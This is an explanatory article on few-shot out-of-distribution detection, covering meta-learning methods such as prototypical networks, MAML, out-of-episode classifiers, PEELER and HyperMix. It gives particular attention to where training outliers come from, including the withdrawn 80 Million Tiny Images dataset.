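# Few-shot out-of-distribution detection: meta-learning methods and where their training outliers come from

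## The task, its vocabulary and the question of where outliers come from

Few-shot out-of-distribution detection combines two older machine learning problems. In few-shot classification, a model must learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples of each. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a classifier must recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, so that a person or a more cautious program can deal with them. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it spreads a total probability of one over the classes it has. Given a photograph of a bicycle, a classifier of dog breeds will label it as some breed of dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn of a medical model that keeps returning confident diagnoses for cases that a doctor should see. The few-shot version arises where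 labelled examples are expensive, new classes turn up often, or each user brings their own classes.

*HyperMix* (Mehta, Liang et al., 2023) points out that few-shot learning and out-of-distribution detection make each other harder. A model with only five pictures of a class must generalise broadly to recognise a sixth, but it then also accepts things that merely look similar. Many methods therefore train the model on auxiliary outliers, which are examples that stand in for unknown inputs. No dataset covers everything outside the known classes, so anyone designing such a method has to choose a source for these outliers, and that choice determines much of what the method can and cannot do.

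### One task with five classes

The test protocol of Mehta and colleagues will serve as a running example. A user supplies five labelled images of each of five classes, say lions, vases, school buses, crabs and guitars. These 25 images form the support set. The model then receives a query set of 20 unlabelled images. Ten each show one of the five classes and are in-distribution (ID); the other ten show something else, such as an hourglass or a dalmatian, and are out-of-distribution (OOD). The model has to name the class of each ID image and reject the OOD images. A task with N classes and K labelled images per class is called N-way K-shot, so this one is 5-way 5-shot.

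Training a neural network from scratch on 25 images would only make it memorise them. Few-shot methods instead practise on a large labelled dataset of other classes, in a phase called meta-training. The practice comes in episodes, small simulated tasks. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, build each one by picking a few classes at random from the training set, picking a few examples of each as the support set, and picking some of the remaining examples of the same classes as queries. The model learns from the support set, the queries show how well it did, and the resulting error drives the update. In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}(D_s)$ is the classifier that the model produces from support set $D_s$, meta-training looks for the model that minimises the average query loss over episodes:

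$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(D_s, D_q)} \big[ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(D_s);\, D_q) \big]$$

The classes used in meta-training are called base classes, and those used in meta-testing, which do not overlap with them, are called novel classes. MiniImageNet, a standard benchmark, has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each. The usual split gives 64 classes to meta-training, 16 to validation and 20 to meta-testing. Sixty-four base classes allow more than seven million different choices of five, so the same combination rarely recurs and memorising one would help the model little. For the test, Mehta and colleagues draw 400 episodes from the 20 novel classes. In each episode, five classes serve as ID and the other fifteen supply the OOD queries.

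This arrangement changes what "unknown" means. In ordinary OOD detection, the developer knows the ID classes from the start, usually has thousands of images of them, and lacks knowledge only of the outliers. Here the lions and vases are as new to the network as the hourglass is. A detector that compared images with the training data would reject all 20 queries, since none belongs to a training class. An image's status can also change between episodes, so the hourglass that counts as OOD in this one may be one of the five known classes in the next. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) gives the example of a task that asks for Newfoundlands and pugs among photographs of dogs, where every other breed is an outlier only because it is absent from the support set. The paper calls this problem out-of-support detection and argues that it needs its own methods. The name OOD detection is still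 more common, but the argument behind the alternative is sound. Meta-training cannot teach the network where the known classes end, and at best teaches it a procedure for working that out from 25 images.

### Scoring a query and judging the scores

A detector needs a score for how familiar each query is. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which can be read directly from the classifier's output. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw outputs into probabilities, and the MSP is the largest of them. If the five probabilities for a query are 0.82, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, the MSP is 0.82. If they are 0.31, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.11, the MSP is 0.31, not far above 0.2, the lowest possible value with five classes. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first query and reject the second.

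Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score and acknowledged its weakness. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is worthless as a measure of confidence. The score can still work because correctly classified images tend to score even higher, and a detector only needs the order to be right. The digit classifier's MSP ranked a known image above a noise image 90% of the time.

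That last figure is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID example gets a more familiar score than a random OOD example, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose the 20 queries of the running example receive these scores:

| Queries | MSP, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ten ID | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.29 |
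| Ten OOD | 0.86, 0.71, 0.62, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.24 |

The ID query has the higher score in 79 of the 100 possible pairs of an ID query and an OOD query, so the AUROC is 0.79. AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a deployed system needs one. FPR@90 is the share of OOD examples accepted when the threshold is set to accept 90% of the ID examples. In the table, a threshold of 0.47 accepts nine of the ten ID queries. Five of the ten OOD queries also score at least 0.47, so FPR@90 is 0.5 even though the AUROC looks respectable.

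Real results on this task are, if anything, worse. Mehta and colleagues tested a standard few-shot classifier on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from the 100 classes of tiny photographs in CIFAR-100. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, the classifier labelled 80% of the ID queries correctly, but its MSP had an AUROC of 0.754 and an FPR@90 of 0.664. More elaborate scores did not solve the problem, and those that rely on a covariance matrix did much worse than MSP, because a handful of examples is too few to determine one.

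The false-positive rate refers to different groups in different papers. Some authors treat the outliers as the class to detect, so their rate is the fraction of ID examples wrongly flagged as outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Near and far outliers

The difficulty of detection depends heavily on which outliers appear. In the few-shot literature, near-OOD outliers usually come from other classes of the same dataset, so they are photographs with the same origin, size and style as the known ones. Far-OOD outliers come from a different dataset, such as images of house numbers when the known classes are animals. The running example is a near-OOD test.

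The distance between the two can be large. Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*, trained a detector with CIFAR-100 as the known data. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and about 0.70 against CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of animals and vehicles differ from CIFAR-100's but are similar in kind. Although CIFAR-10 is a separate dataset, Rafiee and colleagues class it as near because they define nearness by statistical similarity. Their definition is better in principle, since dataset membership is a convenient stand-in that can mislead in both directions.

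Neighbouring fields define their tasks differently. In open-set recognition, a researcher trains on some classes of a dataset and holds back others as the unknowns, which is the same setup as near-OOD detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that work under the OOD name more often takes its test outliers from another dataset, though the underlying problem is nearly the same. Novelty detection is the case with a single known class. Anomaly detection, strictly speaking, also allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. Researchers use these names loosely, and several few-shot methods come from open-set recognition.

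### Two ways to learn from a support set

Prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, learn an embedding $f$, a network that maps each image to a point in a space where images of one class should lie close together. To learn a new class, the method averages the embedded support images of that class into a single point, the prototype $c_k$. It then gives a query $x$ a probability for each class that falls off with distance:

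$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}$$

The network's weights stay fixed at meta-testing, and the method learns a new 5-way task only by computing five averages. On MiniImageNet it classified 68.2% of queries correctly in 5-way 5-shot tasks, better than the more complicated methods it competed with. Its flaw for OOD detection is that the softmax depends only on the differences between a query's squared distances to the prototypes, so the probabilities don't reflect whether the query is far from all of them. The squared distance expands to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - 2c_k^\top f(x) + \lVert c_k\rVert^2$, and the term $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. If a query is at squared distances of 1 and 5 from two prototypes, the nearer class gets a probability of 0.98. If the query then moves away at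 right angles to both prototypes until the squared distances are 101 and 105, the probability is still 0.98.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) takes the opposite course and retrains the whole network for each task. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). What it learns is a starting point: initial weights $\theta$ from which a few steps of ordinary training on a small support set already give a good classifier. Each episode $i$ passes through an inner loop and an outer loop, which *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018) sets out as a pair of updates. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the set named beneath it:

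$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}_i}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}_i}(\theta_i)$$

The inner loop, on the left, makes a temporary copy of the weights and moves it one step of size $\alpha$ towards a lower loss on the support images. The outer loop computes each adapted copy's loss on its own episode's queries, averages these losses over $M$ episodes, and moves the shared starting point $\theta$ to reduce the average. Since $\theta_i$ depends on $\theta$, the outer update must differentiate through the inner gradient step, so MAML requires a lot of computation. The inner loop can also take several steps; *How to train your MAML* (2018) presents that general form. At meta-testing only the inner loop runs, on the 25 support images. Because adaptation is gradient descent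 on a loss, a designer can add examples labelled "unknown" to either loop, which prototypical networks do not allow in the same way.

### Outlier exposure

Neither method, as it stands, has ever seen an input that it ought to reject. Outlier exposure supplies some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, worked with ordinary classifiers that had plenty of labelled data, and added a second term to the training loss:

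$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(k\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The second is computed on auxiliary outliers $x'$ and is smallest when the classifier gives all $N$ classes the same probability. With five classes, the second term is 1.61 when each class gets 0.2, and 3.69 when one class gets 0.96 and the others get 0.01 each. Training therefore flattens the output on the outliers, with the hope that the output also flattens on other unfamiliar inputs, so that MSP separates them better. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5, which barely changed classification accuracy.

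The hope proved justified in their tests, which used only outliers from datasets the classifier had not seen in training. After ten further epochs of training with this loss, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100. Gains this large explain why so many later methods start from this loss and concentrate on finding outliers for it.

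It does make demands on those outliers. They must, to begin with, be disjoint from the known classes. If the outlier set contains lions, the loss pushes down the classifier's confidence on lions, which is the reverse of what the first term is doing. Rafiee and colleagues note that guaranteeing this takes human inspection to remove the overlap. (Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers, but for a different reason. Without that separation the test would measure recognition of known outliers rather than of new ones.)

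The training outliers must also be related to those met in use, but how closely is disputed. Mehta and colleagues object that real outliers are unpredictable, so a model may overfit to whichever set its developers chose. Experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this. Exposing a house-number classifier to ordinary web photographs as outliers made it better at rejecting emojis, which resemble neither the house numbers nor the photographs. Variety seems to matter more than resemblance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they drew the outliers from 10, 30 and then 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well the scores separate the two groups, rose from 78.5% to 85.1% to 85.3%. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped.

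In their experiments, known images with added noise were useless as outliers because the classifier learned to spot the noise. In the text experiments, outliers that differed superficially from the known data gave weaker detectors until preprocessing removed the difference. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural photographs are not very informative on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects where the anomalies are small defects. The auxiliary set therefore has to be close enough to the known data that the classifier can't identify it by a superficial difference, and varied enough to cover the ways later inputs may differ. Closeness to the known data is especially important for near-OOD queries.

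Artificial outliers avoid the need to search for real ones, but they did worse in an early comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produced fake images near the edges of the known classes. This raised average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while further training the same network on real, varied outliers raised it to 0.972. The comparison was strict on the GAN method, because its inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier and Hendrycks and colleagues did not.

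### Whether the outliers can be had at all

The remaining assumption is that someone can obtain the outliers. For the CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web that became a standard source of outliers. Its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, withdrew it in the summer of 2020. Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020), dated Thursday 2 July, places their letter announcing the withdrawal on Monday of that week, 29 June.

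MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images because of its content. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* describes racist and sexist labels, nearly 2,000 images filed under a single racial slur, and pornographic pictures taken without consent. The withdrawal followed research by Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). In the statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduces, the creators say the offensive categories came from their automated collection, which took its search terms from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. They add that the images are too many and too small to check by eye. They apologised and asked researchers to delete existing copies.

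As a partial replacement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in *Outlier Exposure*, the code repository for their paper. The subset still comes from a dataset whose creators wanted every copy deleted, but it excludes images that belong to the classes of CIFAR and two collections of scene photographs, as well as images with divisive metadata. It is large enough for the method, since Hendrycks et al. had found that 50,000 images from the full collection worked nearly as well as the whole.

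This cleaning was possible because the CIFAR classes were known in advance. In the few-shot setting, the user supplies the known classes after training, and they change with every task, so nobody can remove them from the outlier collection beforehand. If the web photographs used as outliers in meta-training include lions, the network is trained to give uncertain predictions for lions before it receives the user's 25 images.

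### Three things called "few-shot"

Researchers use "few-shot" for three different shortages in OOD detection. In the running example, labelled ID examples are scarce because a new task has five images per class, and the model has not previously been trained on any of those classes. The meta-learning methods address this case.

In other work, the outliers are few and ID data are plentiful. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* examines what a detector can learn from "few, one, and zero outlier images" (a phrase from its full title), with an ordinary training set for the normal class. The detector doesn't have to learn a new task, and the difficulty is finding a useful boundary from a tiny sample of outliers.

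The third usage has become common since large models that connect images with text became available. A developer takes such a model, already trained on an enormous collection, and adapts it with a few labelled images of each ID class. *LoCoOp* (2023) does this by prompt learning, which adjusts the text input that represents each class, and *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. The support set may be the same as in the running example, with five images for each class, but the model draws on far more prior training.

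Results from these three settings cannot be compared directly, even when the dataset and the score have the same name. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, an MSP detector reached an average AUROC of 0.731 for Hendrycks and colleagues before outlier exposure. The few-shot classifier of Mehta and colleagues reached 0.754 with images from the same source. This doesn't show that five images per class work better than five hundred, because the first classifier had to separate 100 classes and was tested on outliers from other datasets, while the second had five classes per task and outliers from the remaining classes of the same dataset. Pretrained models make comparison harder still, because their pretraining data may include the supposed unknowns. Rafiee and colleagues raise this objection to record results in which a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of some 21,000 classes,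 distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The pretraining labels already separated many classes of both datasets, so in their view the model had effectively solved the detection problem before the test.

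## Unused training classes as outliers: the out-of-episode classifier

Each meta-training episode leaves most of the training set unused. A 5-way episode on MiniImageNet uses five of the 64 base classes, and the other 59 contain 35,400 images (59 × 600). None of these images, called out-of-episode examples, is labeled as one of the five classes. They are convenient outliers because they come from the same collection as the known images, require no searching or cleaning, and provide a new selection for every episode. The out-of-episode classifier learns to reject them during meta-training.

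### The problem and its test queries

Wang (2020) presented the combined problem in *Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a spotlight talk at an ICML workshop. Wang wrote the paper with Paul Vicol, Eleni Triantafillou and Richard Zemel, and an earlier version appeared at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning.

The group's benchmarks contain two kinds of unknown query. An out-of-episode query shows a class from the same dataset that the episode did not sample, like the hourglass in the running example. An out-of-dataset query comes from a different dataset. The two correspond roughly to near and far outliers, but they also test different things when a model was trained with unused classes as outliers. Its training included many out-of-episode queries from other classes, and no out-of-dataset queries.

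*One Representation to Rule Them All* reports that a few-shot version of MSP, applied to a prototypical network, performed poorly on out-of-episode queries. The softmax ignores overall distance, which would explain this result.

*Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (2020) adopts the out-of-episode test, using 5-way 5-shot tasks with 15 queries from each of the five known classes and 15 from each of five unknown ones. It scores each query by its largest logit, the classifier's raw output before softmax, because a query is probably an outlier if no class gives it a high logit. The paper's own classifier generally did best across the datasets.

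It computes the AUROC separately for each episode and averages over 1,000 episodes. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether one threshold would work across episodes. Suppose that all known queries score 5 and all unknown ones 3 in one episode, and that the scores are 2 and 0 in another. Both episodes have a perfect AUROC, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 4 rejects everything in the second episode, and a threshold of 1 accepts everything in the first. A user with 25 labelled images and no outliers can't tune a threshold for the new task, so the scores need to be comparable across tasks.

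### One training episode

Training with out-of-episode examples adds little to the usual procedure:

1. Build an ordinary N-way K-shot episode from the base classes. All its queries are ID.
2. Draw extra queries from the remaining base classes. These are the auxiliary outliers, and the support set contains no images of their classes.
3. Compute a score $s(x; D_s)$ for each query $x$, which should be high if the query resembles some class in the support set $D_s$.
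4. Turn the score into a probability that the query is ID, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and compare it with the truth using binary cross-entropy.
5. Update the network, discard the episode and sample a new one.

If $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the set of ID queries and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the set of out-of-episode queries, the loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOE}} = -\sum_{x\in Q_{\text{in}}} \log \sigma\big(s(x;D_s)\big) \; - \sum_{x'\in Q_{\text{out}}} \log\big(1-\sigma(s(x';D_s))\big)$$

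In an example episode, robins are a known class and barrels are not. A robin query scores 2.0 and a barrel query scores −1.0, which the sigmoid converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27 of being ID. The robin's loss is $-\log 0.88$, or 0.13, and the barrel's is $-\log(1-0.27)$, or 0.31, so the total is 0.44. The slope of the loss with respect to each score determines how hard training pushes on that score. It is −0.12 for the robin and 0.27 for the barrel, so training pushes the barrel's score down harder than it pushes the robin's up.

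In the next episode, barrels may be a known class and robins an unused one. This exchange is the main advantage of the method over a fixed collection of outliers. If the outliers always came from web photographs, the network could reduce the loss by learning to recognize those photographs, without using the support set. That shortcut fails when base classes fill both roles. Suppose each class supplies known and unknown queries equally often. A network that ignores the support set can then do no better than assign every image a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1.39 for each pair of a known and an unknown query, compared with 0.44 in the example. To get a lower loss, it has to compare the query with the support images.

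At meta-testing, the network embeds the user's 25 images, scores each query against them and applies a threshold. This requires no outliers, so the developer doesn't have to give the user the base-class data.

### Minimum distance, LCBO and the names of the methods

Later papers use several names for the work of Wang's group, which can make one set of ideas look like competing methods. "Out-of-episode classifier" (OEC) refers to the training signal just described. Minimum distance and the learnable class boundary network (LCBO) are ways of computing the score, and either can be used with or without OEC training.

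As *One Representation to Rule Them All* sets them out, both start from a prototypical network with embedding $f$ and prototypes $c_k$:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = -\min_k \lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert, \qquad s_{\text{LCBO}}(x) = \max_k \, h\big(c_k, f(x)\big)$$

The minimum-distance score is the negative distance from the query to the nearest prototype, so closer queries score higher. It has no parameters of its own. LCBO replaces the distance with a small neural network $h$, which takes one prototype and the embedded query and returns a number. Training can therefore shape the boundary around a class, perhaps making it wider in some directions than others or dependent on where the prototype lies. Because $h$ is the same for all classes, it also works for classes it has never seen. The group added a term to the loss to help its models recognise unknown queries.

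Minimum distance avoids the flaw in the softmax. Suppose a query lies at a distance of 5 from the nearest prototype and at least 6 from the others, while typical ID queries lie at a distance of 2. The softmax of a prototypical network uses squared distances, here 25 and at least 36, so the nearest class gets a probability above 0.999. The minimum-distance score is −5, clearly below the usual −2. A negative distance never exceeds zero, so its sigmoid never exceeds 0.5, and the score would need an offset before it could be used in the binary loss. With an offset of 4, this query and a typical ID query would score −1.0 and 2.0, the values in the worked example. LCBO needs no offset because $h$ can return any number.

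The version of OEC that Mehta and colleagues later reran under controlled conditions uses the logarithm of the MSP as its score. For an MSP of $p$, the sigmoid of $\log p$ equals $p/(1+p)$. With five classes, $p$ lies between 0.2 and 1, so the sigmoid, which is meant to be the probability of being ID, lies between 0.17 and 0.5. The loss therefore can't reach zero, and 0.5 is useless as a threshold. Training still raises the MSP on known queries and lowers it on unknown ones, as intended, but the score is still a function of the softmax and has the same flaw.

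Whether a learned boundary is worth having appears to depend on the quality of the embedding. *One Representation to Rule Them All* compares the two scores in 5-way 5-shot tasks with 40 known and 40 unknown queries each. The datasets are CIFAR-100, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets). The encoder was either a network of four convolutional layers or ResNet18, a deeper standard network. The AUROCs were:

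| Dataset | Encoder | Minimum distance | LCBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Four layers | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0.886 | 0.847 |
| CUB-200 | Four layers | 0.667 | 0.720 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet18 | 0.892 | 0.876 |
| Omniglot | Four layers | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Omniglot | ResNet18 | 0.995 | 0.993 |

LCBO wins on every dataset with the small encoder but loses with the large one. This may be because a weak embedding leaves classes with irregular shapes, so plain distance is unreliable and $h$ can correct it, whereas a strong embedding has already gathered each class around its prototype. The paper suggests that learning a boundary may help in smaller or less rich feature spaces, and that a larger $h$ might help with ResNet18.

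The table is informative about the two scores, but it can't show how much training on unused classes contributes, for two reasons. First, the ResNet18 encoder started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes lions and many other things also found in CIFAR-100, so some "novel" classes were probably not new to it. Second, it is unclear whether the LCBO runs included the extra loss term that Wang's group used. *One Representation to Rule Them All* reports only that its own models did well without such a term.

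### PEELER: the same images with a different loss

PEELER, a method for open-set recognition published in 2020, also takes its outliers from unused training classes. Its premise is that an ordinary softmax classifier tends to overfit the classes it trains on and so performs poorly on others. To counter this, PEELER randomly picks a new set of classes to treat as unknown in each episode, and its loss maximises the classifier's uncertainty about them. The method is meant for large-scale classifiers as well as few-shot ones.

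PEELER measures indecision by entropy:

$$H(x') = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(k\mid x')\log p(k\mid x')$$

With five classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.61, when each class has 0.2. Training maximises it on the out-of-episode queries while minimising the usual classification loss on the known ones. The ideal output for an outlier is the same as in outlier exposure, which gives outliers a uniform label, but the gradients differ. If the classifier gives an outlier 0.96 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is 0.76 for the uniform label and 0.18 for entropy. If the probabilities are 0.9996 and 0.0001 instead, the slopes are 0.80 and 0.004. The entropy loss therefore has little effect on the outliers that the classifier gets most badly wrong. This might not matter much if training with the loss starts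 early, before the classifier becomes so overconfident, but it is a reason to be careful about adding the loss to a classifier that is already trained.

In the embedding space, the binary loss with a minimum-distance score moves an outlier away from its nearest prototype. Entropy, however, is highest when the outlier is equally far from all five prototypes, even if they are close to it.

PEELER also replaces the ordinary distance with a learned Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions differently: $d_k^2 = (f(x)-c_k)^\top M_k\,(f(x)-c_k)$, where $M_k$ is the weight matrix for class $k$. If all classes share one matrix, the term $f(x)^\top M f(x)$ is the same for each class and cancels in the softmax, just as $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ does in a prototypical network, so the flaw in the softmax remains. If the matrices differ between classes, the term no longer cancels, and moving away from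 the prototypes can change the probabilities, though it doesn't necessarily make them more even.

Critics of PEELER point out that it only ranks queries and sets no clear line between known and unknown, a problem it shares with MSP and minimum distance. A developer can choose a threshold on the validation classes, but it may not carry over to new classes. The binary loss has an advantage here because it trains the scores of known and unknown queries to fall on opposite sides of zero in every episode.

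A second complaint concerns tasks with a single known class, such as recognising one person's dog. It seems unanswerable as long as the method relies on a softmax. With one class, the softmax gives every input a probability of 1, so the entropy is always 0 and neither training nor scoring can distinguish between inputs. Minimum distance still works because it needs only one prototype. The critics also object to PEELER's low accuracy on the known classes. A better encoder or a smaller weight on the entropy term could in principle raise it, though the smaller weight might reduce detection performance.

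### Text from other tasks

The same idea appeared in language processing at about the same time. A company building a dialogue system often has only a few examples of each type of request it should handle, and the system must also detect requests it does not support. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, call this problem zero-shot OOD detection with few-shot ID classification. The developer has a few examples of each known class and no examples of unknown text for the new task.

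Their solution is a prototypical network trained on many source tasks. In each episode, one task supplies the known classes and other tasks supply text that serves as outliers. The network learns to classify the known text and to keep the outliers away from every known class. Tan and colleagues report that it detected out-of-domain text better than the best existing methods and stayed competitive at classification. Their code repository, *few shot ood*, includes a dataset made from Amazon reviews, split into meta-training, development and meta-testing sets, with out-of-domain examples for the test.

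A task that sorts reviews into positive and negative uses both of its classes, so none is left to supply outliers. This problem is rare with images. Other tasks can provide plenty of text to use as outliers, but that text usually differs in subject as well as in class. A network trained on book reviews, with reviews of kitchen equipment as outliers, may learn to recognise an unfamiliar topic. That helps when a user asks a banking assistant about the weather, but it gives the network little practice for a user who asks to close an account when the assistant handles only balances and transfers.

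### Outliers as a help to classification

Unused classes can also improve the few-shot classifier itself. In *POODLE*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues observe that five images are often too few to show which features matter. If all five photographs of lions show dry grass, the classifier can mistake grass for a feature of lions. Images from the base classes can correct this, because some of them will show grass without a lion. *POODLE* uses these images as outliers, adjusting the classifier to push them away from the prototypes and pull examples of the target classes closer.

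POODLE aims to improve classification, not to reject outliers. But it counts against the worry that training a model to reject outliers must reduce its accuracy, because at least in this setting, examples from outside the target classes carry information about the classes themselves.

### What the base classes must supply

All of these methods except that of Tan and colleagues need a dataset with many more labelled classes than an episode uses. MiniImageNet has enough, since a 5-way episode leaves 59 training classes unused. In a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, it leaves only five, and there are just 252 ways to split the classes, so the network sees each split many times during training. The number of classes probably matters more than the number of images. When Hendrycks and colleagues increased the number of outlier classes for an ordinary classifier, most of the benefit came between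 10 and 30 classes, which suggests that 59 classes are plenty but five are too few. Those exact numbers may not apply to the few-shot setting, because their classifier had a fixed set of known classes and plenty of images.

The base classes must also resemble the unknowns that the system will meet. The usual benchmarks make this easy because they randomly divide one dataset into base and novel classes. Similar classes end up on both sides, so the test outliers closely resemble the training outliers. FC-100, another benchmark made from CIFAR-100, is stricter because it keeps groups of related classes together on one side of the division. A change of dataset is harder still, and in such tests LCBO did worse than plain minimum distance, which has no boundary to learn incorrectly.

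Detection is also harder when the style of the images changes. A model trained on photographs and then given drawings should accept a drawing of a known class and reject a drawing of an unknown one. A detector that treats every unfamiliar style as a sign of an unknown class will reject both. MADOD, a 2024 method for this situation, also treats some randomly chosen known classes as unknown in each training task. Its training data must include several styles, because a network trained only on photographs cannot learn to ignore style.

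Finally, the labels must be right about which images are outliers. The classes in an episode have different labels, but a photograph labelled "barrel" may also show a robin, and two classes may be nearly the same thing under different names. For a rough estimate of the effect of such overlap, suppose two of 64 base classes look identical, and each episode takes five known and five unknown classes with equally many queries from each. When one of the pair is known, the other is among the unknown classes in 5 of 63 cases and among the known ones in 4 of 63. A score based on the nearest prototype can then justify at most a 0.93 probability that an image of either class is ID. With only ten base classes, the other class is unknown in five cases out of nine, and the limit falls to 0.64. An occasional overlap therefore matters less when the base set is large.

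Treating unused training classes as outliers does not help when the dataset's classes differ from the user's. If the base classes are individual breeds of dog, the network learns over thousands of episodes that a Newfoundland is an outlier when the support set shows pugs. If a user then supplies five photographs of pugs to mean "dogs", the detector will reject a Newfoundland.

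## Mixing known and unused classes: HyperMix

Mehta and colleagues' HyperMix also takes its outliers from unused base classes, but it blends them with images of known classes before passing them to the network. For an image that is half robin and half barrel, the network's output should then fall between a confident "robin" and complete uncertainty. The paper also runs seven existing detection methods on the same few-shot classifier, some with outliers and some without, so a reader can see how much the outliers contribute apart from the blending.

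### A network that writes the classifier

HyperMix starts with an encoder $f$, which turns an image into 640 numbers. A linear classifier compares these with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. Normally gradient descent would find the weight vectors. Here a small second network $g$, known as a hypernetwork, computes them from the support images:

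$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s:\,y_s=k} g\big(f(x_s)\big)$$

Each of the five lion photographs yields one weight vector, and their average becomes the weights for "lion". If $g$ returned its input unchanged, $w_k$ would be the class prototype. A trained hypernetwork might instead, for example, give little weight to features that lions share with most other animals. Learning a new task takes no gradient steps, so it requires much less computation than with MAML.

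HyperMix still uses the MSP to score familiarity, so it keeps the flaw of the softmax. With five classes and linear weights, the probabilities depend on at most four directions in the embedding space, and a query can move any distance in the other 636 without changing its MSP. Training can help only by making the encoder and the hypernetwork produce four directions that are useful for detecting outliers.

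Mehta and colleagues first train the encoder on ordinary classification of the 64 base classes and on predicting how far an image is rotated. They then meta-train the hypernetwork for up to 40,000 episodes.

### Blending support images and blending queries

Both parts of HyperMix rely on Mixup, an older technique that averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion. For a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

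$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

ParamMix applies this to the support set and uses no outliers. It adds 25 blends to the 25 support images and passes all 50 through the hypernetwork. A blend of 70% lion and 30% vase counts 0.7 towards the average for "lion" and 0.3 towards the average for "vase". Each class's weights therefore depend a little on the other known classes, which should make the transitions between classes smoother.

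OOE-Mix applies Mixup to the queries, blending a known image with an out-of-episode one. The known image has its ordinary label, and the outlier has the uniform label of outlier exposure, 0.2 for each of five classes. With a mixing weight of 0.7 on a robin and 0.3 on a barrel, the blended label gives "robin" $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.76$ and each of the other four classes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The loss is lowest when the classifier returns these probabilities. HyperMix combines ParamMix and OOE-Mix. It blends only during meta-training, so the user's own images are unaltered.

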